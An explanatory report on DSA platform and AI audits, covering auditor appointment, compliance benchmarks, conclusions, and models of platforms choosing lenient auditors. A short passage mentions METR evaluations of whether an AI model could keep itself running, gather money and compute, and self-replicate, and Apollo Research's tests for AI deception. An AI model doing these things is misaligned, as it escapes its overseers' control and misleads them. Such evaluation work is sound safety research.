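# Auditor discretion and auditor choice in platform and AI audits

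## How platform and AI audits work, and what an audit benchmark is

An audit is a structured, documented examination in which someone gathers evidence and judges whether an organisation meets set criteria. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits by a customer or business partner from third-party audits, which an independent outside body carries out. The best-known third-party audit is the yearly check of a company's accounts by an accounting firm. Legislators have recently applied the method to software. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) lists audit rules or proposals in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States, including New York City.

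The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services, has one of the most developed audit regimes. It places extra duties on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 37, in the text from the Council of the European Union, requires their providers to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor assesses compliance with all the duties in the DSA's due diligence chapter and with any voluntary codes of conduct the provider has signed. A second law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), or the Delegated Regulation, sets out the audit procedure.

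Some of the duties are easy to check, such as a very large platform's duty to publish a transparency report at least every six months. Others are vague. Article 20(4) requires a platform to handle users' complaints about its moderation decisions in a "timely" manner, but the DSA doesn't define "timely". *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Facebook takes the word to mean 72 hours, according to the company's audit report. That figure is a compliance benchmark, which is a concrete threshold or definition for judging compliance with a vague legal duty. The audit criteria are the full set of standards against which the auditor judges the platform, including compliance benchmarks.

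In AI research, "benchmark" usually means a set of tasks with a scoring method for measuring what a model can do. Terzis and colleagues discuss tests of this kind by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR has examined whether a model could keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make copies of itself. These tests measure capability, but someone still has to decide how much capability is acceptable. A compliance benchmark is a decision about what is acceptable, and it need not involve testing a model, as the 72-hour example shows.

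### One audit, from appointment to published reply

Under the DSA, every very large service must employ compliance officers who are independent of its business operations, and these officers organise the audit on the platform's side. The platform chooses the audit firm, but must first check that the firm meets the DSA's conditions on independence, expertise and professional ethics. Neither Article 37 nor the Delegated Regulation gives a regulator any part in the appointment. For its second round of DSA audits, Google again appointed EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms.

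The platform and auditor next sign a written agreement. It contains an exhaustive list of the obligations under audit, the timetable, the channels for requesting data and a procedure for settling disputes. It is annexed to the final report, where outsiders can read it. Before the audit procedures begin, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, its compliance benchmarks, any risk analysis it has already made and an explanation of the relevant algorithms. After that, it must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and test environments. Meta (2024) reported that a dedicated team of more than 40 people spent over 20,000 hours on the audit of Facebook and Instagram, producing documents, answering requests and attending meetings.

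The auditor begins with a risk analysis. For each obligation, it estimates its risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, based on the chances that a service of this kind breaks the rule, that the platform's own controls miss the breach, and that the auditor misses it too. A higher risk requires more extensive work. The auditor then writes down its audit criteria and a materiality threshold, which is the size of error or deviation beyond which its findings would change.

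The first-round auditors gathered evidence under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial statements. Solarova and colleagues describe its techniques: inspecting records or code, watching staff carry out a procedure, interviewing people, obtaining confirmation from third parties, and re-performing a procedure independently. To check the complaints duty, for example, an auditor might read the written policy, interview the team, draw a sample of complaints and calculate how long each took. The auditor must choose the sample without interference from the platform and justify its size.

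EY's examination of Google covered 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025, and the firm completed its reports, one for each service, on 27 August 2025. An auditor delivers its report to the platform, which forwards it to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU establishment. If the overall opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an audit implementation report. In this formal reply, the platform must set out what it will do and, for any recommendation it rejects, give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. Google's reply lists measures it has taken or will take and explains why it will not implement some recommendations.

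The platform must publish the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential information, or passages whose publication would endanger security or harm users, but it must give regulators the complete version and its reasons for the removals. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), the second full round of reports came out in late November 2025, which fits the three-month limit for EY's August reports.

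### Who may serve as auditor

Article 37(3) contains a general ban on conflicts of interest and three specific limits:

- The firm must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit to selling none in the 12 months after it.
- The firm may not audit the same platform under Article 37 for more than ten consecutive years.
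- The firm's fee may not depend on the result of the audit.

Recital 8 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law) gives examples of forbidden non-audit work, including advice on internal controls, staff training, software development, subcontracted content moderation and one-off tests of a moderation system. The recital ends with an exemption for firms that have performed statutory financial audits, so the firm that audits a platform's accounts may also audit its compliance with the DSA. Terzis and colleagues note that the Commission added this exemption after the first draft. They read it as an invitation to the Big Four, who went on to win most of the first-round work, and they doubt that a firm with both contracts would lightly publish a negative report on a client's recommender system.

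The limits are narrower than they look. The fee rule covers payment for the current audit but not the prospect of reappointment next year, which may be worth more. The rule on non-audit services covers only work related to the audited matters, so unrelated tax advice, for example, is a problem only if it amounts to a conflict of interest under the general ban. The ten-year cap has no matching minimum, so a platform may change auditors after every report. For the 19 services designated first, the cap cannot force a change of auditor before 2033. Their first reports were due by 25 August 2024, a year after their duties began, as Anna Morandini, a doctoral researcher at the European University Institute, explains in DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*.

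Each audit also covers the platform's compliance with Article 37 in the previous year. A returning auditor therefore has to assess an arrangement it was part of, and must explain in its report how it kept that assessment objective.

### Who sets the compliance benchmarks

Commentators disagree about who sets the audit criteria. Morandini writes that the Delegated Regulation leaves their definition to auditors. *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act*, published on Verfassungsblog, goes further, arguing that without binding norms or technical guidance, auditors are almost free to decide how to interpret the DSA and so become regulators. Deloitte, which audits LinkedIn under the DSA, by contrast told its clients that the criteria follow the internal benchmarks of the platform's management, and that the final text no longer suggests that an auditor can substitute its own. Terzis and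 colleagues take both positions in one paragraph, saying that the audited company initially formulates the benchmarks and then that the auditor has primary responsibility for them.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Commission's regulation requires the platform to give the auditor the "benchmarks used by the audited provider to assert or monitor compliance", so the platform has already written them. Article 10(2)(a) requires the auditor's report to include audit criteria "defined on the basis of" that information. Under Recital 22, the auditor draws up its methodology without influence from the platform but bases the criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Article 8(1)(b) allows an auditor who finds the platform compliant to still add remarks on the benchmarks.

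The platform sets the compliance benchmarks, and the auditor uses them as the starting point for defining the audit criteria. No public authority has to approve the benchmarks or the criteria in advance. The Commission can issue guidelines on some duties, and the DSA tasks it with promoting voluntary standards for these audits.

The text does not make clear how an auditor should treat a benchmark it considers too lax. Suppose a platform interpreted "timely" as within 60 days and always met that deadline. Under recital 16, the platform could pass, because the conclusion should be "positive with comments" when the auditor deems it compliant "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider" but has remarks on those benchmarks. Under the articles, however, the conclusion has to be negative if 60 days is not timely in law. Each conclusion under Article 8 concerns compliance with an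 obligation of the DSA itself, and an auditor can give a "positive with comments" conclusion only after finding that the platform complied.

Holznagel defends this stricter reading. He argues that the DSA is itself the criterion, and that an auditor who adopts the platform's definitions checks compliance with the platform's interpretation of the law. In his view, the reference to benchmarks can only mean that auditor and platform should use compatible metrics, though he grants that the regulation is "somewhat ambiguous". His legal argument is stronger, since a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Still, an auditor who would rather defer to the client can find support in the wording, and EY largely deferred to Facebook in the first round of audits.

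The European Commission published a draft of the regulation in May 2023 and received 44 replies, which it summarises in the memorandum that opens *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2023). Auditing firms said they would find it difficult to establish criteria on their own without benchmarks from the platforms or third parties. They worried that results would not be comparable and that their own independence might suffer. According to Deloitte, the decision to base the criteria on management's benchmarks matched what numerous audit providers and platforms had recommended. The large firms were therefore asking for less of the power that some commentators say they have.

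Auditors still have plenty of discretion. They judge whether a benchmark is adequate, set the materiality threshold and pick the sample. Two firms could accept the same 72-hour benchmark for answering complaints and disagree about whether a platform meets it, because one tolerates late answers to 5% of complaints and the other to only 1%.

### Conclusions, assurance and the overall opinion

The auditor reaches one of three audit conclusions for every obligation. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" also means it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the finding. "Negative" means the platform did not comply. The auditor may attach operational recommendations and a timeframe to either of the last two conclusions.

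Auditors must reach each conclusion with reasonable assurance, which Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance, based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. Everyone the Commission consulted favoured this level, although some auditors and platforms warned that it would be hard to reach in the first year. The level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is in the finding, not how demanding the criteria are, so an auditor can be very sure that a platform met an undemanding benchmark.

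If the auditor cannot reach that level of confidence, it issues no conclusion on the obligation and must explain why in a statement called a disclaimer.

The auditor uses the separate conclusions to form an overall opinion on the service's compliance with the DSA. One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that fails a single duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails twenty. Morandini, writing for the DSA Observatory, notes that the Commission did not follow calls for a higher threshold. Codes of conduct get their own opinions, so a failure there does not affect the main opinion.

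Taken literally, this scheme means an auditor could disclaim a conclusion on several important obligations and still give a favourable opinion. A fully positive opinion requires a positive conclusion on every obligation, so any disclaimer rules it out. But a "positive with comments" opinion requires only that at least one conclusion carries comments and none is negative.

A negative opinion requires the platform to reply and gives the Commission information that may lead to enforcement, but it carries no automatic penalty. In recital 1, the Commission describes audits as one of several sources for its supervision.

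### Why these are AI audits

Much of what the auditor has to examine is machine learning. Recital 28 covers recommender systems, which select and rank what each user sees, advertising systems, and content moderation systems, which detect and act on prohibited material. Recital 25 extends to chat functions built on large language models. The Commission suggests methods including experiments in simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service, and adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to make a system fail. The auditor largely decides how much of this testing to do. It must test the platform's internal controls, but it must test compliance with the obligation itself, including by testing algorithms, only when it has reasonable doubts or judges such tests necessary.

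The regime has also directly covered a leading AI developer, OpenAI, since 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The additional duties apply by January 2027. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. They consider it unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat, which may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. The first audited period starts four months after notification of the designation. The auditor, which OpenAI will choose and pay, must finish its report within a year of that start, so the first DSA audit of ChatGPT is due around the start of 2028.

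### The disputed claim in four links

Terzis and colleagues warn that differences between auditors "may incentivise platforms to choose their assessors and auditors based on their benchmarks". They also say the differences could push the industry towards common benchmarks. The most pessimistic critics add that platforms that choose auditors this way will do only what their chosen auditor's standards require. This full argument depends on four linked claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

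1. Vague duties. The law uses terms such as "timely" without fixing a threshold, so somebody other than the legislator has to supply one.
2. Differing benchmarks. Auditors would hold the same conduct to different standards. As platforms write the initial benchmarks under the DSA, the differences would lie mainly in how readily a firm accepts them, what deviation it tolerates and how hard it tests.
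3. Choice of auditor by benchmark. Platforms can tell the lenient firms from the strict ones, and they appoint, keep or replace auditors for that reason. A change of auditor is weak evidence by itself, because a platform may also switch over price, expertise or the quality of the work.
4. Minimal compliance. Having secured an easy standard, the platform does what earns a favourable audit and leaves the conduct or risk that the law targets largely as it was. A lenient audit does not guarantee this result, since the Commission can still investigate and fine a platform whose auditor was satisfied.

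## The view that companies will favour lenient auditors

Before any platform had published an audit under the DSA, critics predicted that platforms would seek out lenient auditors. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warned that the law gave auditors no concrete guidelines and feared this would encourage "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to legitimise its practices while neglecting its responsibilities. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, saw the same risk in any firm under contract to the company it examines, because the firm might cater to its client's interests. They called such firms second-party auditors and reserved "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer.

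Terzis and colleagues made the fullest case that companies will favour lenient auditors in June 2024, two months before the first DSA reports were due. They drew on the legal texts, companies' submissions to public consultations, and the services that audit firms were advertising. Their paper is a forecast, and they did not measure how strict any auditor was or find out why any platform had chosen its auditor.

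### Why benchmarks might become negotiable

The auditor comments on the platform's benchmarks, and the platform revises them for the following year's audit. Terzis and colleagues call this "benchmark-as-we-go" and expect it to make the auditor and the platform depend on each other. After several rounds, the auditor would be judging the platform by benchmarks the auditor had helped to shape.

An auditor that dislikes a benchmark can also record its doubts in a "positive with comments" conclusion, without risking the dispute that a negative conclusion would cause.

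Auditors also use different methods. One may create fake user accounts and record what a recommender system shows them, while another inspects documents and interviews staff. These methods differ in price and in how much they might embarrass the client, and few if any studies compare how well they work on social media. Terzis and colleagues conclude that the choice of method is a commercial decision whose effect on the audit's result is unclear.

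Evaluators also look for different things. Apollo Research designs tests for deception by AI models, while the product Fiddler Auditor tests for properties such as robustness, fairness and privacy. The systemic risk duties require platforms to assess and reduce risks to rights, elections, minors and public health. These duties are broad enough that either kind of specialist could build an audit around its own interests. A platform could therefore influence the findings by choosing a firm that focuses on areas other than the platform's weaknesses.

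In the consultation on the Delegated Regulation, Google also argued that auditors might interpret "reasonable assurance" inconsistently, because the field was new and lacked settled rules. Google was objecting to a demanding standard, so its statement is not neutral evidence, but it shows that a large buyer of audits had thought about differences between auditors.

An audit firm may subcontract specialists to examine an algorithm or a risk to fundamental rights. Terzis and colleagues suspect that these specialists will want more work from the same circle of firms and will lean towards favourable findings. They also doubt that a lead auditor would faithfully include a specialist's negative opinion in the final report. They draw on research into audits of multinational groups, where lead auditors struggle to supervise the firms that check foreign subsidiaries. That research documents problems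 of knowledge and supervision, so it is still conjecture that specialists will bend their findings.

The last element is the disclaimer, which Terzis and colleagues expect auditors to resort to for questions that call for social and political judgement, such as a recommender system's effect on public debate. An audit firm could then remain strict about deadlines and paperwork while giving no view on the most serious risks.

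### Three possible markets

How freely platforms can choose an auditor depends on who sells audits. Terzis and colleagues sketch three possible futures, which they admit are arbitrary and perhaps oversimplified.

In one scenario, the Big Four absorb the start-ups that test AI models, and they negotiate benchmarks and methods with their clients. These firms have long gained business from legislation. The accountants Deloitte and Waterhouse, after whom two of them are named, helped write a British railway law of 1868 that required the kind of bookkeeping their firms specialised in, and both firms became major railway auditors. By 2017, the Big Four served 497 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500 share index. Over the same period, they and their industry bodies resisted attempts to legislate how they should audit.

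In another future, start-ups overtake the Big Four and offer a range of competing methods. They depend on venture capital and need steady income, so they find it hard to turn away clients who want a gentler test. In a third future, universities, non-profits and open-source communities develop peer-reviewed methods. Their funding does not depend on the companies they audit, and audit fees go to other non-profits.

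Platforms could most easily shop for a lenient auditor among the start-ups, whose methods differ most and which most need the money. Among the Big Four, a platform would have fewer firms to compare, and the firms might converge on similar standards. Those standards could still be low, since clients would have helped to negotiate them, but a platform would gain little by switching firms. The first round of DSA audits, most of which went to the Big Four, looks more like this market than the other two.

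### Honest auditors, selective clients

A platform can gain from choosing its auditor even if every auditor is honest. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp made this argument about credit ratings, which are agencies' grades of the risk that an investment will not pay what it promises. The company that sells the investment, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings became biased upward only shortly before the financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp identified the growing complexity of the assets as a trigger that could explain the delay.

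In one model of credit ratings, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. When the asset is simple, the forecasts nearly agree, and the issuer gains little by choosing among them. When it is complex, the forecasts differ more, and the highest may be well above the asset's true value. An issuer that publishes only the highest forecast will mislead any investor who takes it at face value, even though no agency has biased its forecast.

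The same reasoning applies to a vague legal duty. Suppose an auditor scores how well a platform handles complaints, and the score equals the platform's true quality plus a normally distributed error with an average of zero. The platform's true quality is one standard deviation of that error below the pass mark, so it should fail. It has about a 16% chance of passing, which happens only if the auditor errs in its favour by more than one standard deviation.

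If the platform can choose among four auditors whose errors are independent, and each has about an 84% chance of failing it, the chance that all four would fail it is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. In the other half of cases, at least one would pass it, and a platform that could foresee the verdicts would hire one that would pass it. Choice roughly triples the platform's chance of passing, from 16% to 50%, even though its conduct hasn't changed and no auditor is dishonest.

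Giving auditors less discretion shrinks the effect. If the law or a technical standard left less room for judgement and so halved the typical error, the same platform would be two standard deviations below the mark.

| Auditors' errors | Random auditor passes the platform | Kindest of two passes it | Kindest of four passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size, independent | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| Original size, correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 25% | 37% |
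| Half the size, independent | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| One third the size, independent | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Halving the error cuts the gain from choosing among four audit firms from 34 percentage points to less than seven. The most lenient auditor is still about four times as likely as a random one to pass the platform, but false passes are now uncommon.

Letting platforms choose their auditors also makes a pass less informative. Suppose half of all platforms are one standard deviation above the pass mark and half are one below. If auditors are assigned at random, 84% of the platforms that pass deserve to. If each platform picks the most lenient of four auditors, nearly all the good platforms pass, but so do half of the bad ones, and only 67% of passes are deserved. A regulator who knew about the selection could discount the reports, but one who took them at face value would be misled like the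 investor.

The example assumes that auditors' errors are independent, which is unlikely among large firms that follow the same assurance standard and begin with the same benchmarks from the platform. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 (second row of the table), the most lenient of four auditors passes the platform 37% of the time, still more than double the rate for a random auditor.

The example also covers only one duty, whereas a DSA auditor judges all of them. If a platform fell equally short on two duties, and each auditor's errors on the two were unrelated, a random auditor would pass it on both only 2.5% of the time, and the most lenient of four would do so about 10% of the time. A platform with many weak points would need a firm that was lenient in general, because it could not expect to find one that happened to be generous about every weak point.

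The most demanding assumption is that the client can foresee the verdicts. Issuers in the ratings market often can. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) explains that an issuer typically sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. The paper quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, as saying, "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". Clarkson added that the market does not know which agencies saw a deal and were not hired to rate it.

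A platform under the DSA has no such preview, and it cannot withhold an unfavourable report. It must predict an auditor's leniency from the firm's proposal, conversations with the firm and its earlier reports. The DSA's publication rule makes this easier, because any platform can read how EY treated Facebook's 72-hour benchmark before deciding whether to invite EY to bid. If these clues were worthless, the platform's chance of passing would fall back to 16%. A real platform's foresight is presumably between none and the perfect foresight in the example.

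### Auditors who soften to keep a client

The other version of the prediction is that auditors will change their behaviour to keep clients. An auditor that notices a breach or doubts a benchmark will report less than it believes.

The classic account comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. A lenient auditor fails to report the breach. In a companion article from the same year, DeAngelo explained why an auditor might be tempted to do this. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises both papers.

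In this explanation, a first audit costs an audit firm more than later ones because the firm has to study the client. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid less than the first audit will cost them and expect to recover the loss in later years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm charges €800,000 for a first audit that costs it €1 million, then €900,000 for each repeat audit, which costs it €800,000. It loses €200,000 on the first audit and needs two renewals to recover the money. The client can end the relationship at any time, which gives it bargaining power over the firm.

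A strict report can reduce the chance of renewal, which the DSA's fee rule does not cover. Assume that the platform renews a lenient auditor's contract with a probability of 90% each year and a strict auditor's with a probability of 50%. Under the ten-year cap, nine further audits are possible after the first. The expected number of further years is the sum of the chances that the firm is still in place after one renewal, after two, and so on up to nine:

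- lenient auditor: 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 5.5 years
- strict auditor: 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁹ ≈ 1.0 year

A strict auditor therefore gives up about 4.5 years of work, or €450,000 in profit. With only one more year of work to expect, it would on average recover just half of its initial loss.

The firm must weigh that profit against the expected penalty for a bad audit, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting harm. The harm includes fines, lawsuits and the loss of other clients. If exposure would cost the firm €3 million, leniency pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 15%, since 15% of €3 million is €450,000. Above that level, the firm does better by being strict, even though it will probably lose the client.

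The renewal odds in this example are extreme. Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* reports that only about 5% of companies change their financial auditor each year. If a lenient auditor instead has a 95% chance of renewal each year and a strict one 85%, they can expect 7.0 and 4.4 further years respectively, so the strict auditor loses about 2.7 years of profit. Leniency is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 9%. A small difference in renewal odds still matters because the auditor faces it every year.

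An audit firm has less incentive to be lenient if it discounts future profits, and the incentive shrinks as its term runs out. If the firm values money a year from now at roughly 10% less than money today, the cost of strictness in the original example falls from 4.5 years of profit to about 2.9. It falls further as the cap approaches. After the ninth audit only one renewal remains, and strictness costs 0.4 of a year's profit. At the tenth audit the firm cannot be reappointed, so strictness no longer puts a renewal at risk. If auditors are lenient because they hope for renewal, the same firm should become stricter with the same client towards the end of its term.

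DeAngelo also saw a reason for auditors not to give in. An auditor who cheats for one client risks losing the others if the cheating is discovered, and Simunic and Stein report that DeAngelo treated the expected profits from those other clients as a "collateral bond". A large firm has more of these profits to lose than a small one, so it should be more independent. This counts in favour of the Big Four, for whom DSA audits are a small part of the business. But if one of them also audits the platform's accounts, a strict DSA report puts both contracts at risk.

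Simunic and Stein objected that, as of 1986, nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, on which the theory's low first bids and later profits depend. They also found the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a breach very vague. A large bond gives a firm a reason to report the breaches it finds, but it is less clear why it should make the firm better at finding them.

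Bolton and colleagues formally modelled a similar conflict at rating agencies. The agency announces its fee, receives a private and imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer buys only a good rating, so an honest bad rating earns the agency nothing. If the agency gives a good rating after a bad signal, investors learn of the lie when the investment defaults, and they ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates its ratings whenever the fee is larger than the expected loss from damage to its reputation.

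In the model, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors trust them blindly, and during booms, when defaults are rarer and a false rating is less likely to be discovered. They also give more generous ratings to issuers that return often or bring large deals. In platform auditing, one company may own several services that each need a report every year, so almost every client is a large repeat customer.

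More competition does not necessarily help. A second rating agency can give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance of a good rating and lets it publish only the better one. In the model, a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one for a broad range of parameter values. New auditors might therefore make audits cheaper or more expert, but also make it easier for companies to find a lenient auditor.

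The comparison with ratings does not fully hold, because the DSA bans result-based fees and so removes the immediate reward that drives inflation in the ratings model. Bolton and colleagues find that an upfront fee has this effect on rating agencies, although it does not stop issuers from shopping for the best rating.

Audit errors are also harder to expose than rating errors. A borrower's default is public, and investors learn something from it about the rating. No such event follows when an auditor accepts a slack reading of "timely" or a thin assessment of risks to elections. The error may come to light only if the Commission, a researcher or a later auditor examines the same conduct and disagrees. Where that seldom happens, even a large bond does little to discipline the firm, because the firm is unlikely to lose it.

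### Whether clients want leniency

Both versions of the prediction assume that the client prefers a lenient auditor. Research on financial audits gives some reason to doubt this. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, studied what matters to members of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's auditor. The accuracy of the auditor's opinion was among the strongest influences on their choice. How well the auditor communicates with management and the committee also mattered, and the difference in weight between the two factors was not statistically significant.

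Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for a demanding auditor. Simunic and Stein note that companies often move from a local accounting firm to a well-known national one when they first sell shares to the public. One explanation they discuss is that investors cannot tell whether the managers are honest, and a credible auditor reassures them.

A platform could have a similar motive. If it expects the Commission to investigate, a report from a firm known for severity may be worth more to it than a lenient one. But audit committees exist to protect shareholders, who lose money when accounts are wrong. The users and wider public whom the DSA protects have no seat on the body that appoints the auditor, and even the compliance officers work for the platform. The findings of Doxey and colleagues are evidence against the idea that every client shops for leniency, but they are weaker evidence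 about clients whose auditors look after the interests of outsiders.

### Selection without a visible switch

An outsider looking for opinion shopping would naturally start with platforms that have changed auditors, as X has, but a platform can also select for leniency in several ways without changing auditors.

Before the first appointment, the platform can ask several firms how they would test a duty, how large a sample they would draw and how many late answers they would tolerate, then hire the firm with the most lenient answers. The published report includes the winner's contract but not the rejected proposals, so readers cannot compare them. Clarkson described the same gap in the ratings market.

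The platform can negotiate a short timetable, a small team or a budget too small for experiments on the live service, even though it cannot simply delete a duty from the contract. Terzis and colleagues point out that the parties decide how long the audit takes, and that auditors may face more evidence than they have time to examine. They also expect platforms to withhold commercially sensitive information or demand strict guarantees before releasing it. An auditor who lacks the time or the data can then issue a disclaimer, and the platform avoids a negative conclusion. The published contract reveals some of these limits, but readers would need to know what a thorough audit requires to recognise them.

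A platform that happened to get a lenient auditor in its first year can reappoint it. The decision looks like loyalty, and it may save money because the firm already knows the platform's systems. If platforms keep lenient auditors and drop strict ones, the average auditor in place becomes more lenient over time, even though no firm has changed its standards.

**Offering other work.** An audit firm may sell many other services, and the DSA leaves some room for it to do work for a client that is unrelated to the audit. Terzis and colleagues cite a multibillion-dollar agreement between KPMG and Microsoft as an example of the ties between audit firms and technology companies. The prospect of more consulting work from a client that large can influence an auditor even if the client never mentions the audit.

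When an auditor shares a critical draft, the platform can hint that it will invite other bids next year. If the auditor softens the report, the platform has no reason to carry out the threat, so a very effective threat would produce no changes of auditor. A low rate of switching could therefore mean that auditors are strict and clients are satisfied, or that auditors have learned to soften their reports to be reappointed. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the drafts, the losing bids or a second examination of the same conduct by someone the platform did not choose.

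## The view that professional rules and public reports keep auditors strict enough

Clients have paid their own auditors since the railway age, and the accounting profession has developed rules to limit how much that payment influences the audit. Audit firms kept those rules when they began auditing platforms. The firms and the Commission also point to outside pressures: a firm's reputation, the threat of lawsuits, reports that anyone can compare, and a regulator that can fine a platform regardless of what its auditor concluded.

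### Suitable criteria and the client's reading of the law

The main rulebook is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the assurance standard that the first-round auditors followed. Its publisher, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), writes standards for accountants worldwide. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter".

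An auditor may take on the work only if the criteria are suitable. Ciferi's guide to the standard lists five tests: the criteria must be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough for reasonably consistent evaluation. The word "timely" alone fails the reliability test, because one auditor might accept a week and another a month. Limits of 72 hours and 60 days would both pass that test, but an auditor could reject the 60-day limit as biased in the platform's favour. On paper, the standard gives an auditor grounds to ask the client for a specific number and to refuse one that is biased in the client's favour.

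It is hard to find auditors using their power to call a platform's definitions inadequate. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold starts at seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to infringers, and he found no instance in the Facebook report where EY explained that one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

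Under the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, part of Australia's standard for compliance work, the client and the auditor agree on the criteria, and the auditor normally accepts criteria set in law as suitable. A similar habit may explain why EY's Facebook report copies the DSA's wording as the criterion and adds Meta's definition where one exists. Using the law's wording works well when the law sets a deadline in days, but badly when it only requires something to be "timely".

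ISAE 3000 also distinguishes direct from attestation engagements. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the client's conduct against the criteria. In an attestation engagement, someone else, often the client, measures it, and the auditor checks the result for material errors. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) is built around a statement by the client. Google's managers signed a declaration that YouTube had complied except for listed breaches, and EY examined the declaration and gave its own opinion on compliance. The managers took responsibility for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks".

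The rationale for this division is that the client knows its own systems and that a signed statement makes its managers answerable for their claims. The division also keeps auditors from assessing their own work, as would happen if a firm devised a benchmark for a platform and then tested the platform against it. The audit firm Mazars (2023) asked the Commission to require a management statement so that the two roles would be clear. It wanted the Commission or an independent body to set the criteria, including materiality thresholds and sampling rules, with the platforms' own criteria serving until then.

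The arrangement does not guarantee a clean report. Google's managers conceded partial non-compliance with some duties, and EY's overall opinion on YouTube was negative.

### Why auditors decline to interpret the law

Assurance firms have long refused to decide legal questions. Under *AT Section 601*, a standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, a compliance report "does not provide a legal determination", though lawyers may find it useful in making one. An accountant can verify that Facebook answered a sample of complaints within 72 hours, but only a court can settle whether that is "timely". EY's contract with Meta accordingly excludes "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY's YouTube report gives no assurance on Google's legal determinations.

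But if the auditor doesn't interpret the law, the client's interpretation determines the result. An auditor could instead adopt an interpretation for the audit, explain it, and leave the final decision to the courts. FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, came close to this when it judged whether X's terms of service were in clear language. According to Holznagel, it ran specific readability tests and disclosed the benchmark. He accepts that if every firm did the same, audits would become more subjective and firms would disagree, much as lower courts do. He considers this an advantage because it would bring several perspectives to the question of what the law requires.

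Article 38 of the DSA, which requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, illustrates the harm of an auditor staying silent. NGOs complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this option on after users selected it, and Holznagel notes that EY did not mention the problem. In May 2026, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced that it would examine whether manipulative design prevents people from choosing such a feed (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The investigations fall under neighbouring articles, and opening them is not a finding of a breach, but the regulator thought the issue serious enough to pursue.

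### The dispute over disclaimers

Audit firms are most cautious where the Commission is already investigating. A position paper from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors that they should often give no conclusion on an obligation under investigation. According to John Albert, writing for the DSA Observatory, the paper's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. In the first round of audits, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on the systemic risk duties. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in all, including the ban on manipulative design and the duty to protect minors.

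Professional rules and the European Commission's Delegated Regulation both allow auditors to issue disclaimers. The IAASB's standard requires an auditor to disclaim or withdraw if it cannot obtain enough assurance and a qualified conclusion would be insufficient. The dispute is about whether an open investigation makes assurance impossible.

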